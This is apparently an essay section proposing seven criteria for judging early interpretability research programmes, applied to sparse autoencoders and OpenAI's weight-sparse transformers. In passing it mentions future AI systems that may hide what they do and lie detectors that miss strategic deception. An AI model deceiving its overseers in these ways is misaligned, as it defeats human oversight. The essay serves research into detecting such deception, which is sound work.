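Duerr and Fischer argue that variety suits the early stages of research, since scientists can explore incompatible ideas at the same time even though they can't accept them all. For AI safety, the assumptions most worth varying are probably about when dangerous systems will arrive, how much they will resemble current models, and whether they will try to hide what they are doing. A funder also has to give each programme enough money for a fair test, which limits how many it can support.

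### Seven criteria

These ideas, together with the record of interpretability research, suggest seven criteria for judging a programme early.

Before an experiment, researchers should write down a result that would count against their central claim. For example, the DeepMind team predicted that SAE probes would do better on unfamiliar data, and the prediction failed. Researchers can still blame a particular SAE and keep their faith in the method, which is the problem Lakatos identified. They should therefore also state in advance which excuses they would accept and what would follow from each. If they blame reconstruction error, for example, the probes should improve as the error falls.

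**A control on which the method should fail** is a case where there is nothing to find, such as the nonsense task with "is" and "when". Controls help estimate the share of bad programmes that would pass the test, which is the number in the calculation that people most often ignore. If a method also "succeeds" on most of its controls, its other successes deserve about as much weight as the toy demonstration. But each control rules out only one way of being fooled, and many results are partial and therefore open to dispute.

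A new method should be compared with the strongest simple baseline, tuned by someone who wants the baseline to win and who uses the same data and the same amount of effort. This test is hard on young methods, which have to compete with mature ones, and today's baseline may fail on later models. Nanda and colleagues suggest simulating that situation with current models. To study how people might interpret an AI whose outputs they cannot judge, researchers can agree not to read a current model's outputs, or to show them only to a weaker model. If a method beats the baseline only under this restriction, that is some evidence it will be useful later, provided the restriction is realistic.

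**Cost and share explained at several model sizes.** Suppose researchers study three models, each ten times larger than the last. The cost of explaining one behaviour rises from 1 to 20 to 400, and the share they can explain falls from 60% to 45% to 30%. If both trends continue, the next model will cost 8,000 and they will explain 15%, so the programme needs a better method before a larger budget. Real results may not follow such a clear trend, and a new algorithm can break it. Some behaviours also don't exist in small models, such as the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, which only the largest Chinchilla model had.

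Nanda and colleagues judge a proxy task by asking whether success on it would make researchers believe they were closer to their goal. A funder should also ask whether failure would make them less confident, because a task that can only raise confidence doesn't test the programme. The main weakness of proxy tasks is that researchers may get better at them without getting closer to the goal. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score very well on a poorly chosen benchmark and still miss every strategic deception.

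One option is for the researchers and the funder to agree in advance on a deadline and a minimum result, and for someone with no stake in the programme to decide whether the researchers have met them. People who work on a method can nearly always see a promising next step, so they are poor judges of when to stop. However, outsiders know less about the work and may favour results that are easy to understand. Any fixed deadline will also end some programmes that would have recovered later, as the environmental research on IQ did.

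To judge whether a method will arrive in time, the researchers estimate when it will be ready, add the time developers need to adopt it, and compare the result with when people will need it. In the invented example, the plan for the better test is worthwhile only if a successful result would have at least a 70% chance of arriving in time. This judgement depends on forecasts about AI, and informed people's forecasts differ by decades. A funder can do the calculation for an early date and a late one, and work on refining the forecast only if the decision changes.

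The seven criteria should not carry equal weight, because failing a control casts doubt on a programme's positive results, while losing to a baseline may leave its scientific value intact. A programme in its first month can reasonably have only a falsifiable claim and a plan for a control, but it should set a date for meeting the other criteria.

### Two-week checks and drifting proxies

Nanda and colleagues apply several of these ideas at Google DeepMind. In their "focused projects", they first choose a problem whose solution would help advanced AI go well, then find a proxy task for it on today's models. In exploratory projects, they follow their curiosity for a fixed period, stopping every few days to ask what they have found. At the end, they try to show that their insights help with some proxy task. They aim to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, and drop it if they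 see no sign of progress. They advise extending the period at most once and talking to someone outside the project. They allow more time for research with slower experiments, such as work on new model designs.

Their other main rule is to spend a few days trying simple methods first. Each extra part of a method is another thing to adjust and another place for mistakes. Which methods count as simple depends on what a team already has, so a group with trained transcoders should treat attribution graphs as a standard tool.

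Two weeks may be too short to recognise a good idea. Suppose a good direction has only a 30% chance of showing promise in a two-week attempt. A team that stops after one attempt will abandon 70% of its good directions. Three independent attempts at each would reduce that to 34%. Nanda and colleagues allow repeated attempts with different approaches, and they use the limit to prompt a conscious decision about whether to continue, not to end the work automatically. This makes the rule more sensible but easier to evade, since researchers who decide whether to extend their own projects can usually find a reason to go on.

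Choosing the proxy task after the research can also be misused. The team accepts choosing it afterwards in exploratory projects because nobody knows beforehand what an open-ended investigation will find. But if researchers try 20 tasks, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck, they have a 64% chance of getting at least one false success. They can guard against this by repeating the result on another task that they or an outsider chose before seeing that result.

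Even a well-chosen proxy task can stop tracking the real goal once researchers optimise for it, a problem known as *Goodhart's law*. Nanda and colleagues recommend that researchers regularly look for flaws in their own proxies. A reviewer of their proposal objected in June 2026 that they had not explained how or when to do this, or who should do it, and that a researcher might not notice when a proxy had stopped working. This gap is serious because a team has little reason to question a task on which its scores are rising.

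One remedy is for an outsider to keep a second task that the team never sees. Suppose a lie detector's score on the team's own task rises from 70% to 90% over a year, while its score on the hidden task rises from 68% to 80% in the first six months and then stays there. The team has probably spent the second half of the year learning the quirks of its own task. Both tasks could still become worse measures of the real goal, so the outsider should replace the hidden task when new models appear.

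Another critic thought that proxy tasks put interpretability researchers at a disadvantage, because they do the extra work of studying a model's internals but compete with methods that skip it. On this view, only work that improves a score survives, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. Nanda and colleagues had partly answered this by treating a correct prediction as a possible proxy task. They want new tools to be compared with baselines, and claims to understand a model to lead to predictions that are not obvious. A programme should say beforehand whether it is offering a tool or understanding, because otherwise it can claim understanding whenever its tool does worse than the baselines.

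### SAEs at three dates

The criteria would be more convincing if they had worked on past decisions, so the table applies them to SAEs at three dates, using only what researchers knew at each one. We assume that in October 2023 a funder had set a six-month limit for producing a useful result.

| Criterion | October 2023 | May 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that could prove false | Readable features in a one-layer model, but usefulness untested | Three of Casper's ten forecast results achieved, but none of the seven harder ones | SAE probes did worse than expected on unfamiliar data |
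| Control | SAEs with restricted learning not yet tested | Still not tested | Still not tested |
| Strongest baseline | No practical advantage shown | No practical advantage shown | Prompts and ordinary probes usually better |
| Cost and share explained | One very small model | Ran on Claude 3 Sonnet, but had features for about 60% of London boroughs | GPT-4 with an SAE predicted text like a model trained with 10% of its compute |
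| Proxy task | None agreed | Hand-picked demonstrations | Several failures, but some help in an auditing game |
| Six-month limit | Just set | Passed a month earlier | Passed 11 months earlier |
| Arrival in time | Unknown | Complete feature lists unlikely without better algorithms | Already usable for discovery |

In October 2023, the criteria would have favoured a small first stage. The idea was new, the features were readable, and nobody knew whether the method would run on a large model. That stage should have compared SAEs with probes as well as training larger SAEs, because the comparison was quicker and more likely to reveal a fatal problem.

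By May 2024, Anthropic had shown that SAEs could run on a commercial model. This was a success, but how much it should have raised a funder's confidence depends on how many bad methods would have achieved the same. If 95% of good methods and 60% of bad ones could do this, the result would raise a 10% chance of success to 15%, the level at which completing the invented programme breaks even. A funder should have paid for practical comparisons next and delayed any large expansion. If one comparison had then failed, the chance would have fallen to about 9%, using the earlier odds for a major and a minor advance.

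By March 2025, the criteria supported the DeepMind team's decision to make SAEs a lower priority while still recommending them for discovery. The auditing game was a reason to continue some of the work, since the successful teams had used SAEs among other tools. The criteria would mainly have changed the timing. With a six-month limit, someone would have had to justify the lack of practical comparisons in April 2024, almost a year before the team announced its decision.

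This test is biased in favour of the criteria, because several of them come from what went wrong with SAEs. A fairer test would include programmes that looked bad early and later succeeded. Neural networks, which Potts notes were once unfashionable, are an obvious candidate. A funder who required them to beat the strongest baseline would probably have stopped supporting them during the years when simpler classifiers did equally well. The criteria therefore reduce the risk of funding programmes that fail but increase the risk of dropping ones that would have succeeded. This trade-off is more acceptable if other funders use different rules.

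### Weight-sparse transformers today

OpenAI's research on weight-sparse transformers is a better test case because nobody knows yet how it will turn out. Its best result, the bracket circuit, meets the requirement for a falsifiable claim, but only for one simple behaviour.

The programme does less well on controls. In the independent replication, pruning also found a circuit for the nonsense rule, but that circuit was larger than the one for the real task, which suggests that the method can partly separate real mechanisms from false ones. OpenAI used a somewhat different procedure to find its own circuits, so the replication is an imperfect control for them.

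OpenAI compared sparse models with a baseline of dense models only on the size of their circuits. This comparison doesn't show whether a sparse model helps anyone find a dangerous flaw sooner than questioning the original model would.

The most serious obstacle is that sparse models need at least 100 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Most of their non-zero weights also have no short rule that reliably describes when they matter, so only a small share of each model is explained. The bridges to dense models could avoid much of the extra computation, but OpenAI has published results only for a very small dense model.

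This evidence seems to justify another small stage, but not a sparse model at the level of GPT-3. By Steinhardt's rule, the next experiment should be the control, because it needs only small models and could remove much of the case for continuing. Researchers would repeat the 16-fold comparison with a stricter ablation test and add several nonsense tasks. If pruning still found small circuits for the nonsense tasks, the team could reasonably blame the pruning method rather than sparse training, as the researcher who ran the replication did. If that explanation is right, a better pruning method will find much larger circuits for nonsense tasks than for real ones.

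If the sparse models pass, the money should go to bridges before larger sparse models. A suitable one-year target would be to use a bridge to predict several mistakes by a dense model with at least a billion parameters. A second team would spend the same number of hours looking for the same mistakes using only prompts, and an outsider would compare the two lists.
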